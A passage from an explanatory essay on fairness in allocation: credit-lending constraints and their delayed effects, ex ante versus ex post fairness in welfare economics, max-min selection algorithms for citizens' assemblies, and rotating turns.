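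|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% and 20% | +10.5 |
| Same size | 40% | +12 |
| Twice the size | 60% | +9 |
| Three times the size or more | 80% | −3 |

In the last row the bank makes 80 loans to the disadvantaged group and expects 28 defaults, compared with 2 defaults on 20 loans before.

Liu and colleagues call the outcome improvement, stagnation or decline, according to whether the group's average score rises, stays the same or falls. As the approval rate goes up, the average first climbs, because the bank starts with the safest borrowers. It peaks when the next borrower's chance of repaying drops to two-thirds, then falls. In the example, the group improves at approval rates below 75 percent, stagnates at 75 and declines above that. It does better than under the bank's unconstrained policy only at rates between 20 and 50 percent. Between 50 and 75 percent, its average score still rises,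 but by less than it would without the constraint.

In this model, a profit-maximizing bank doesn't cause decline if it breaks even at a repayment probability above two-thirds, because it refuses everyone whom a loan would hurt on average. A bank that lost only $150 on a default would break even at 60 percent, so even without a fairness rule it would lend to some people whose scores would fall on average. Requiring equal approval rates only among people who would repay can also push lending too far, according to *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019).

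The model measures how well a borrower is doing by credit score alone, although a loan that pays for a car may be worth a lower score. It covers only one round of lending, and the score changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions.

Decision rules also affect how much effort people make. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) cites research in which equal approval rates widened the gap between groups' incentives to improve. It suggests limiting that gap directly. In its experiments, this limit worsened the objective the most when the groups already differed in the characteristics the planner wanted people to improve.

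### What a cautious lender loses later

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (November 2026) uses a version of the same model to argue that ignoring fairness can also have a delayed cost, which falls partly on the lender. Take an applicant with a 79 percent chance of repaying, just below the bank's break-even point. A loan loses the bank $5 on average today. Suppose that repaying would raise the applicant's chance of repaying the next loan to 90 percent, making that loan worth $50 to the bank. With a 79 percent chance of repayment, the first loan brings an expected gain of about $40 in the next round. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more. If the bank refuses the first loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

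In the study's main theorem, a lender gives some weight to the rejection rate of the group it rejects most. Raising this weight never lowers any group's approval rate. If lending to disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point makes them cheaper to serve later than refusing them would, any weight below a certain level can be improved on. After one round, some fairer policy is at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for at least one of them.

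If fairness instead means closing the gap between groups, the lender may also turn away good applicants in the advantaged group. The result then holds only if the gain from one group outweighs the loss from the other.

The study tested this on American credit scores for white and black consumers. With score changes of 75 and −150, the lender's second-round losses were lowest when it lowered the cutoff for black applicants from 655 to about 580 and left the cutoff for white applicants almost unchanged. When the lender had to close the gap instead, the cutoff for white applicants rose from about 600 to as much as 700, and the lender's later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

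These figures count only the second round. When the cutoff is close to the break-even point, the first-round loss is tiny compared with the later gain, so including it wouldn't overturn the theorem. With a cutoff 75 points lower, the first-round loss could be large.

The study's use of approvals to measure fairness is also a problem, because more approvals don't always help the people who get them. In one test where scores could only fall, black applicants became less able to repay as the lender gave more weight to fairness. A lender that judged itself by accuracy still appeared to improve, because once people had defaulted, refusing them counted as a correct decision.

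The two papers are compatible. A profit-maximizing bank refuses applicants whose chance of repaying is between two-thirds and its break-even point, although a loan would raise their credit scores on average. Lending to them may also pay off for the bank later. Lending to people below two-thirds lowers their scores on average. Both papers start from real credit scores but simulate what happens next, so how many people fall between the two thresholds, and how much a repaid loan helps them, remain open questions.

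### Firms that choose how to comply

Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz showed how a constraint can do harm immediately. In their example, a bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Suppose each group has 300 members.

- In the advantaged group, 200 people repay with a chance of 75 percent and 100 with a chance of 25 percent. The bank lends to the 200.
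- In the disadvantaged group, 100 people are certain to repay and 200 are certain to default. The bank lends to the 100.

To help the disadvantaged group, the regulator requires that the same share of good borrowers (those who would repay) get loans in each group. But the disadvantaged group is already ahead by this measure, since all 100 of its good borrowers have loans, compared with 150 of 175 (86 percent) in the other group.

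The bank can close the gap by lending to the riskiest 100 people in the advantaged group, which would cost it 125, or by refusing 14 of the disadvantaged group's good borrowers, which would cost it only about 14. It chooses to refuse them, so the disadvantaged group gets 86 loans instead of 100, the advantaged group gets no more than before, and the bank earns less.

The regulator wrongly assumed that only people who repay benefit from a loan, whereas in the example every borrower values a loan equally. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a constraint can't hurt the disadvantaged group in this way if the regulator's measure correctly identifies which group is worse off under the bank's own policy. The bank profits most from each group at the level of benefit it would choose freely, and profits less the further it moves from that level in either direction. If the constraint makes the bank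 give both groups the same level of benefit, the most profitable level lies between the two it would have chosen. The worse-off group's benefit therefore rises or stays the same, and everyone in it who would have had a loan still gets one.

The regulator doesn't need to know exactly what a loan is worth to each person. If its estimates are off by at most a factor of 1.2 in either direction, a measured gap between the groups of more than 1.44 to 1 (the square of 1.2) guarantees that it has identified the right group.

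This remedy prevents harm but doesn't ensure a gain. If the regulator in the example requires equal approval rates, it correctly identifies the disadvantaged group, since the rates were 67 and 33 percent. But lending more to that group would mean lending to people who are certain to default, so the bank instead cuts the advantaged group's rate to 33 percent, leveling down as Hu and Chen's classifiers did. The model also assumes that the bank knows everyone's chance of repaying and that customers can't go to another bank.

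Banning the use of group membership can be even worse. Suppose two groups are the same size, and half the people in each have children. In one group, people with children have a two-thirds chance of repaying a loan and people without children have a one-third chance. In the other group, these chances are reversed. A bank that requires at least a 60 percent chance of repayment lends to half of each group if it can see who belongs to which. If it can't, everyone appears to have a 50 percent chance of repaying, so nobody gets a loan, and both groups and the bank are worse off.

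There is some evidence of such effects outside lending. Many American states and cities have adopted "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, partly to help minority applicants. Ben-Porat and colleagues report that Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found in 2016 that these rules lowered minority applicants' chances of getting a job, as one would expect if employers who can't see a record guess from race instead. Since December 2012, insurers in the European Union have had to set premiums without regard to gender, and the gap between what men and women pay has since widened. The rules may not have caused all of the change in either case, but in both, firms still had other information they could use to tell the groups apart.

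## Equal chances and equal outcomes

When a benefit is indivisible, a fairness rule can destroy nearly all of it even if nobody reacts to the rule. Bertsimas and colleagues give a two-person case in their 2011 paper. The planner can give everything to one person, for utilities of 1 and 0, or split it so that each gets a tiny amount, say 0.01. Max-min fairness selects the split. The total falls from 1 to 0.02, a price of fairness of 98 percent. (The 11 percent limit for two parties doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the planner can mix outcomes.)

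A coin toss is one way to mix them. Each person then has an expected utility of 0.5, which is the max-min solution in expected utilities, and the expected total stays at 1. Once the coin has landed, though, the outcome is just as unequal as if one person had been given everything without a toss. Economists call a judgment made before the result of chance is known *ex ante* and one made afterward *ex post*. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that even the Pareto principle has ex ante and ex post versions, since people can agree about a gamble and disagree about its results.

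### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Harsanyi's thought experiment about not knowing one's place in society was not his only argument for maximizing the total. In 1955 he also gave a theorem. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, set out its premises:

1. Each person ranks risky options by expected utility.
2. The planner's ranking of risky options obeys the same axioms.
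3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the planner.

It follows that the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, rejected the second premise. Suppose a government has one indivisible good, and Ann and Bob have equal claims to it, so giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. One of the axioms, independence, implies that swapping one prize in a lottery for an equally good prize leaves the lottery's value unchanged. Take a coin toss that gives the good to Ann on heads and to Bob on tails. Replacing "Bob gets it" with "Ann gets it" makes Ann certain to get the good. Independence therefore implies that the toss is no better than giving the good to Ann outright, although only the toss gives Bob a fair chance.

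Critics replied that a planner who accepts Diamond's reasoning can never stop tossing the coin. Once it has landed for Ann, the planner can again either give her the good or toss, and the same argument seems to favor another toss. Harsanyi added in 1975 that people's genes and life histories are already largely a matter of luck, and he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer than this natural lottery. Hardly anyone thinks that randomly shuffling everyone's genes would be an improvement.

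Epstein and Segal defend Diamond. They replace independence with the requirement that if two options are equally good overall but people disagree about which they prefer, an even chance of the two is better than either. With some milder conditions, this makes the planner's score a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people, proportional fairness applied to expected utilities is one such function, because it multiplies the two expected utilities. It scores a coin toss for the good at 0.25 and giving the good to either person outright at 0.

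They answer the point about endless tossing by having the planner take past chances into account. In their example, two people compete for one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and there are two units of money to share. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The plan with the highest product of expected utilities is to toss for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. Suppose Ann wins. Equal money now leaves utilities of 12 and 2, a product of 24, whereas giving Bob all the money leaves 10 and 3, a product of 30. A planner who starts afresh would therefore give Ann's money to Bob. A planner who also counts what each person would have received if the coin had landed the other way keeps to the original plan. Likewise, Ann keeps a prize she has won because Bob has already had his chance.

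Whether someone has had a fair chance therefore depends on when the planner starts counting. If the count begins before birth, people with unlucky genes have already had their fair chance, but if it begins on the day of the decision, they haven't. Epstein and Segal leave the starting point open, so they don't settle the dispute over whether genetic luck counts as a fair chance.

Lotteries can also guard against partiality, a benefit that doesn't depend on Diamond's argument. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly for this reason. Someone who cares only about the total can also support a lottery if officials would choose badly when left to choose freely.

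### Deciding before or after the event

Suppose snow is about to cut off one of the two towns, with an even chance for each. An hour of nursing will yield 3 units in the open town and 1 in the other, and neither clinic has a limit on hours. If the authority waits for the snow and then applies max-min fairness, each town gets 75 units. If it applies max-min fairness to expected utilities beforehand, it plans to send every nurse to the open town, which gets 300 units while the other gets nothing, so each town expects 150. But when the snow comes, the authority will want to abandon this plan because it leaves the cut-off town with nothing. A planner who maximizes the total sends every nurse to the open town whether the decision is made before or after the snow.

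Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that this holds beyond the example. If a rule always picks Pareto-optimal solutions and gives everyone the same expected utility whether the planner applies it before or after the event, then it must maximize total utility, possibly weighted.

His other theorem requires only that nobody expects to do worse when the planner decides early, along with independence of irrelevant alternatives. These conditions allow rules that equalize utilities on some scale, as well as rules that maximize the total. The equalizing rules meet the first condition because the average of two solutions with equal utilities also has equal utilities, and a planner who decides early can always choose that average or something better.

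Proportional fairness fails the test. Suppose a planner divides units between Ann and Bob, and a coin flip determines what is available. On heads, they have 100 units to share. On tails, Ann can get up to 100 and Bob up to 20, and units can't be transferred between them. A planner who waits for the flip will divide the 100 units equally on heads, so Ann expects 75 and Bob 35. A planner who decides before the flip allows for Ann's possible windfall and promises Bob 90 of the 100 units on heads, so each expects 55, which is worse for Ann. Max-min fairness gives the same results here and fails too, because it lets Ann keep the windfall when Bob can't share it. Strict equality passes, but only by cutting Ann to 20 on tails.

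Prettenthaler (2007), in *Catastrophic risk and egalitarian principles for relief programmes*, points out that "help the worst-off" is ambiguous when a government can spend money both before and after a flood. The worst-off may be the people in most danger before the flood, but afterward they are the people whose homes were flooded.

Many people switch standpoint in the same way. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) describes a lottery with ten red and ten blue tickets, in which one household already holds all the red ones. Asked to divide the blue tickets, most people give them all to the other household, which makes the chances equal. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue and can divide the blue tickets again, many split them evenly. This is fair to both households at that moment, but it means the first household had a 75 percent chance of winning from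 the start. This reversal was the most common pattern in the experiment. Andreoni and colleagues also had participants plan ahead and offered them ways to commit to a choice, and concluded that the most common attitude is consistent over time. On this reading, people who redivide the tickets are still following the same rule about how to divide whatever is undecided, rather than aiming at particular overall chances.

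### The case for judging outcomes

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues that a concern for equal chances can lead to an absurd result. Suppose climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt those near the equator, or do the reverse, and that the world will be much worse off either way. Because everyone has a chance of gaining, it is possible that nobody's expected utility falls. In that case, a planner who considers only expected utilities would have to call the change harmless, despite being certain that it will do harm.

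Fleurbaey therefore requires the planner to rank one option above another if it is better however chance turns out. For each possible outcome, he finds the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution (the measure Atkinson used for inequality). He then takes the expected value of that level. The table applies this criterion to four cases, using an α of 0.5. Ann and Bob each expect 2 in every row.

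| Case | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain equality | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| One winner | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 1 |
| Shared fate | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Ann alone takes a risk | 4, 2 | 0, 2 | 1.71 |

The one-winner case scores below certain equality even though Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle. Fleurbaey replies that they are indifferent only because they don't know how the coin will land. The planner knows that one of them will get 4 and the other 0, and that the loser would object if informed. When everyone shares the same fate, the criterion follows expected utility. It therefore accepts Otsuka and Voorhoeve's gamble, which averages 110 and which a prioritarian planner had to refuse.

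On this view, Diamond's coin toss is no better than giving the good to Ann, unless having had a fair chance is itself a benefit to Bob. The philosopher John Broome thinks planners can count it as one. Doing so makes the toss better than simply giving Ann the good and explains why one toss is enough, but someone has to decide how much a lost chance is worth.

The last row of the table is harder to defend. Ann's gamble doesn't affect Bob, yet his presence lowers its score, and whether she may gamble can even depend on his utility. Suppose Ann could trade a certain 2 for an even chance of 5 or 0. The gamble scores worse than the certain 2 if Bob has 2 (1.92 against 2), but better if he has 0 (0.63 against 0.5). The dead have the most certain utility, so a planner who includes everyone would need to know how well past generations lived before approving a risk for the living. If the planner leaves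 out the dead, the ranking can change as people die.

Fleurbaey proves that an inequality-averse planner must give something up to avoid this problem. Suppose the planner lets people take a risk that affects only them, provided that they share the same fate and their expected utility rises. Ann's gamble in the last row is then better than certain equality if it pays 0.01 more on each side of the coin. Certain equality is better than a shared gamble of 2.99 each on heads and 0.99 each on tails, which averages 1.99. But an inequality-averse planner prefers the shared gamble to Ann's on both heads and tails, because 2.99 each is better than 4.01 for one and 2 for the other, and 0.99 each is better than 0.01 and 2. Only a planner who ignores inequality and maximizes a total, weighted or not, avoids this cycle. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) describe anyone more egalitarian than Harsanyi as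 having to choose between irrationality and paternalism. Paternalism seems the smaller fault when a gamble is sure to produce a loser, as in the one-winner case, and the larger one when Ann risks only what is hers.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people, selected at random, who study a policy question and make recommendations. Organizers usually write to thousands of random households and draw the panel from those who volunteer. For Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, they wrote to 30,000 households, and 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places. About 63 percent of the volunteers were in the highest education group, compared with 27 percent of the population.

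Organizers correct for this with quotas for characteristics such as age, region and education, so that any panel drawn resembles the population. These quotas constrain the outcome, and they rule out equal chances. With equal chances, each volunteer would have had a 6.4 percent chance of selection. But if the highest education group gets 27 percent of the places, its members have an average chance of about 2.7 percent, and everyone else averages nearly 13 percent.

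In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues accept the quotas and apply max-min fairness to volunteers' chances of selection. Listing every possible panel would take far too long, so their algorithm starts with a few. It then gives each volunteer a weight, which is the shadow price of their guaranteed chance, and finds the panel with the largest total weight. It adds that panel to the lottery and repeats these steps until no new panel would raise the lowest chance.

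Suppose a panel has two seats and 11 volunteers. The quotas require one graduate and one non-graduate, and one person who is worried about climate change and one who isn't. An older method filled the seats one at a time, each time choosing from the category with the fewest volunteers per remaining seat.

| Volunteers | Number | Chance each, seat by seat | Chance each, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried graduates | 6 | 5.6% | 12.5% |
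| Worried non-graduates | 2 | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Unworried graduates | 2 | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Unworried non-graduates | 1 | 33.3% | 75% |

A worried graduate can serve only alongside the one unworried non-graduate. The older method picks that person a third of the time, and one of the six worried graduates then takes the other seat. Max-min fairness raises the worried graduates' chances by putting the unworried non-graduate on the panel three times out of four, which lowers the chances of the four volunteers in the middle rows. The chances add up to two seats under either method, so fairness doesn't reduce the total.

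Flanigan and colleagues compared their algorithm with the older method on data from ten real assemblies. In most of them, the older method gave some volunteers a chance of selection well below 1 percent. In Climate Assembly UK, the new algorithm raised the lowest chance from 0.03 percent to 2.6 percent. Under the education quota, no method could have guaranteed everyone more than about 2.7 percent. By the time the paper came out, organizers had used the new algorithm to select more than 40 assemblies.

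The people with the lowest chances are those whose characteristics are all overrepresented among the volunteers. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the baseline is the volunteers or the whole population. Graduates as a group still get their share of the seats, and each graduate who volunteers has a smaller chance only because so many other graduates do. In a 2020 paper on self-selection, Flanigan, Gölz and others used the whole population as the baseline and tried to equalize each person's chance of ending up on the panel, allowing for how likely they are to volunteer.

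Later work deals with side effects of the algorithm. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) converts the lottery into a list of, for example, 1,000 equally likely panels, so that organizers can draw a number in public, and finds that this reduces fairness only slightly. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) addresses lying. In the example, a worried graduate who claims to be an unworried non-graduate raises their chance from 12.5 to 36 percent, and nobody can check how worried they are. The incentive to lie comes from some people's very high chances, which a rule based only on the lowest chances does not limit. In 2024 Carmel Baharav and Flanigan proposed an objective that penalizes chances that are too high or too low.

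### Taking turns

If the same good comes up every week, the planner hardly needs chance, because Ann and Bob can take turns. After ten weeks, each has received it exactly five times. Tossing a coin each week would give them equal chances, but after ten tosses the gap between them would average about two and a half prizes, and about one time in nine somebody would have won at least eight. Alternating makes both their expected and final shares equal, so the dispute between Diamond and Fleurbaey doesn't arise.

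The nursing authority with only three staffing plans could also alternate between the two extreme plans. This would give the towns the same averages as drawing lots between the plans, without the risk that one town does badly for many weeks in a row.

Taking turns works only if a good week makes up for a bad one. A patient who needs a kidney can't wait for the next round, and a town with no nurses this week may have emergencies whose harm next week's nurses can't undo. Where people get only one chance in a lifetime, a lottery is often the closest available substitute for taking turns.

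Going first is also an advantage. If each year of waiting reduces the value of a turn by 10 percent, then over four years of alternating turns the person who starts gets a total value of 1.81 and the other gets 1.63, where a turn in the first year is worth 1. Giving one person the first and last years and the other the two in between narrows this to 1.73 and 1.71, and a coin toss can decide who gets which years.

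Past decisions can also limit later ones. Andrea Lodi and colleagues, in *Fairness over time in dynamic resource allocation with an application in healthcare*, study where to station ambulances each day. Moving too many vehicles overnight is impractical, so each day's layout has to be similar to the previous day's. The planner looks for a sequence of layouts that evens out coverage over the whole period, but perfect equality may be impossible.

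A rotation also has to be short enough that everyone gets a turn. For its Council of 500, ancient Athens combined a lottery with a limit of two one-year terms per person, so a large share of citizens served at some point. With Climate Assembly UK's volunteers and quotas, all the volunteers in the less educated groups would have had a seat after about 8 assemblies, while those in the highest education group would have needed about 36.
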